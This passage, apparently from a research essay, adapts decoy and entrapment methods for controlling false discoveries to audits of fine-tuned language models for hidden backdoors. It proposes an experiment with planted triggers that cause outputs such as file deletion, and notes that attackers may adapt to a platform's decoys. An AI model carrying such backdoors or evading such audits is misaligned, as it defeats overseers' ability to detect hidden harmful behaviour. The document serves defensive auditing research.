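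Statisticians have related tests for knockoffs. In *Deep Knockoffs*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018) train a neural network to generate knockoffs, then check them by swapping. They make two data sets, one listing each sample's original variables followed by its knockoffs and the other listing the knockoffs first. If variables and knockoffs are exchangeable, the two data sets have the same distribution. One test finds each sample's nearest neighbour and records whether it comes from the same data set. This should happen half the time, and a higher rate means the knockoffs are imperfect. Other tests compare the correlations in the two data sets or the average distances between samples. Without the swap, the shuffled copies that failed in Barber and Candès's simulations would pass these tests.

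Romano and colleagues note that even rough knockoffs, which fail these tests, sometimes control the FDR, so they also measured the error directly. For each of five kinds of data, they simulated an outcome that depended on 30 of 100 variables, ran the filter at the 10% level and counted the false selections, repeating this 1,000 times. Knockoffs that matched only the variables' averages and correlations controlled the FDR for three kinds of data. They failed for the other two, one where extreme values were common and one where variables were weakly correlated but strongly dependent. The neural network's knockoffs controlled the FDR for all five. Fan and colleagues' finding that matching averages and correlations can be enough does not apply to every kind of data.

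Etourneau and Burger suggest training a generator to produce peptide decoys, and an auditor could do the same for audit decoys. Such a generator will tend to pass the test it was trained to pass, so the auditor should judge its decoys by a different test.

### Hiding known-false candidates in a real scan

An auditor can also use entrapment to compare the estimated error with a measured one during a real scan. ProteoBench's *DIA Ion Entrapment*, an early-stage public test for peptide search tools, uses the bounds from Wen and colleagues to judge a tool's error estimate. The estimate is valid if the upper bound on the false share is below the rate the tool reports, and invalid if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

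In the earlier example, a platform hid 500 clean adapters among 2,000 uploads, and the scan flagged 46 adapters. If the platform applied these rules to its 10% level, using the combined estimate as the upper estimate, the result would be valid if none of the 46 was a hidden adapter, inconclusive if one to four were, and invalid if five or more were. With 2,000 hidden adapters and the same number of flags, the result would be valid if up to two of the flagged adapters were hidden ones, inconclusive if three or four were, and invalid if five or more were.

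### A proposed experiment

Passing these checks would not show whether decoys work better than repeated sampling or models of known status. The experiment below could compare all three. Nobody appears to have run it, and its numbers are rough calculations.

The researchers would make 15 clean and 5 backdoored fine-tunes of each of 30 base models, 600 in total. The clean fine-tunes should differ in data and training method, and ideally come from several teams. In each backdoored one, a condition in the prompt would trigger one of ten outputs that code can recognise, such as a deleted file or an unprotected password.

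For each model, the researchers would collect two sets of session records. A record would list the prompt's features, such as "hurried user" or "mentions a year", next to the model's output, with any wording that reveals the prompt removed. For each of the ten outputs, an auditor would read the first set and propose the condition that seems to make that output more common. A judge would then score the claim on the second set. This gives 6,000 claims, and each would compete separately with three decoys:

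- **Shuffled:** the auditor's best claim about the same output after a program has shuffled the features among the records, which the judge scores on shuffled records.
- **Written by the audited model:** an invented claim about the same output.
- **Written by an unrelated model:** an invented claim from a model with a different base and developer.

Code would test each claim by counting the outputs on 1,000 new prompts. A claim would be true if its output is at least 10 percentage points more common with the condition than without it, whether or not anyone planted that behaviour. The written decoys need the same check.

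For each kind of decoy, the researchers would compare the estimated false-flag share with the true one. The final lists would be too short for a precise comparison, since an auditor who found 100 true claims would have only about 11 false ones in a list at the 10% level. The researchers should also divide the number of false target wins by the number of decoy wins over a larger group, such as the top tenth of the pairs with a false claim. With fair decoys, this ratio is about 1.

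The top tenth would contain about 590 pairs, or 20 per base model. If the outcomes of pairs from the same base model have an average correlation of 0.1, these pairs provide as much information as about 205 independent pairs, enough to detect a win rate of 60%. Detecting 55% would take at least 78 base models. If the correlation is 0.57, as the token scores of the clean fine-tunes suggested, a test with 30 base models could detect only win rates of about 70% or higher, and detecting 60% would take more than 110 base models. Adding more fine-tunes of the same base models would help very little.

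Existing collections of models are too small or too uniform. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B covering 14 hidden behaviours, as well as versions of a smaller Qwen model. The models were trained in several ways, which is useful because some proved much harder to audit than others. But the collection covers only two base models, and its main comparison is with the original Llama rather than with clean fine-tunes. Its auditing agent also makes ten predictions about each model, and the audit counts as successful if any prediction is right, so a successful audit could still contain nine false flags. TrojAI's largest collection of large language models has 147 models.

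The researchers would also test the two rival methods on the same models. They would give repeated sampling the same number of queries and use some of the clean fine-tunes as references for the conformal method. They should adjust the judge's instructions on a few base models outside the 30 to avoid tuning any method to the test.

| Result | Position it favours |
|---|---|
| The ratio is close to 1 for all three kinds of decoy and for most base models, and decoys find at least as many true claims as the other methods | Decoys, including those written by a language model |
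| The ratio is close to 1 for shuffled decoys but 1.5 or more for written ones | Decoys, but only for claims with a condition to shuffle |
| Tests on fresh outputs keep the true share below 10% and find more true claims | Repeated sampling |
| Both decoys and fresh outputs give wrong error rates, and comparison with clean fine-tunes corrects them | Models of known status |

The last result is possible because a biased judge can distort the estimates from both decoys and repeated sampling. Madras and colleagues relied on replication, whereas this experiment would check every method against counts made by code. The experiment would not cover scans for unknown trigger phrases, which would need a similar test with decoy payloads.

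### When valid decoys stop working

Decoys that pass every check can stop behaving like false flags after someone changes the scanner or the judge. In *Advancing proteomic discovery through optimized multi-stage scoring and deep learning-enhanced open search*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved a peptide search engine by replacing its simple linear scorer with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The new scorer picked up subtle patterns specific to decoys and gave decoys lower scores, so the estimated FDR became too low.

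Splitting the decoys into two halves prevents the scorer from memorising the decoys used for counting. The scorer trains on one half as examples of wrong matches, and only the other, hidden half counts towards the estimate. Doubling the number of hidden decoys that pass makes up for the half used in training. If 8 hidden decoys and 200 targets pass, the estimated share of false flags among those targets is 2 × 8/200, or 8%. The split may not help if all the decoys share a trait, such as a phrase that a language model overuses, because the scorer could learn the trait from one half and penalise it in the other.

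The models under test can change too. One team's detectors in TrojAI did well on the fourth round of models but did not generalise well to the second and third. But in a later round with question-answering models, detectors did almost as well when the backdoors worked less reliably, with a median drop of less than 0.05 in the area under the ROC curve. These results are about detection, and we don't know how such changes affect decoys. Attackers may also change their habits once they learn how a platform makes its decoys.

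An auditor should repeat the checks after every change to the scanner or judge. Recounting wins takes fairly little work because the clean models and their decoys already exist. The auditor can also keep hidden candidates in every scan, which may reveal a change that nobody had noticed.
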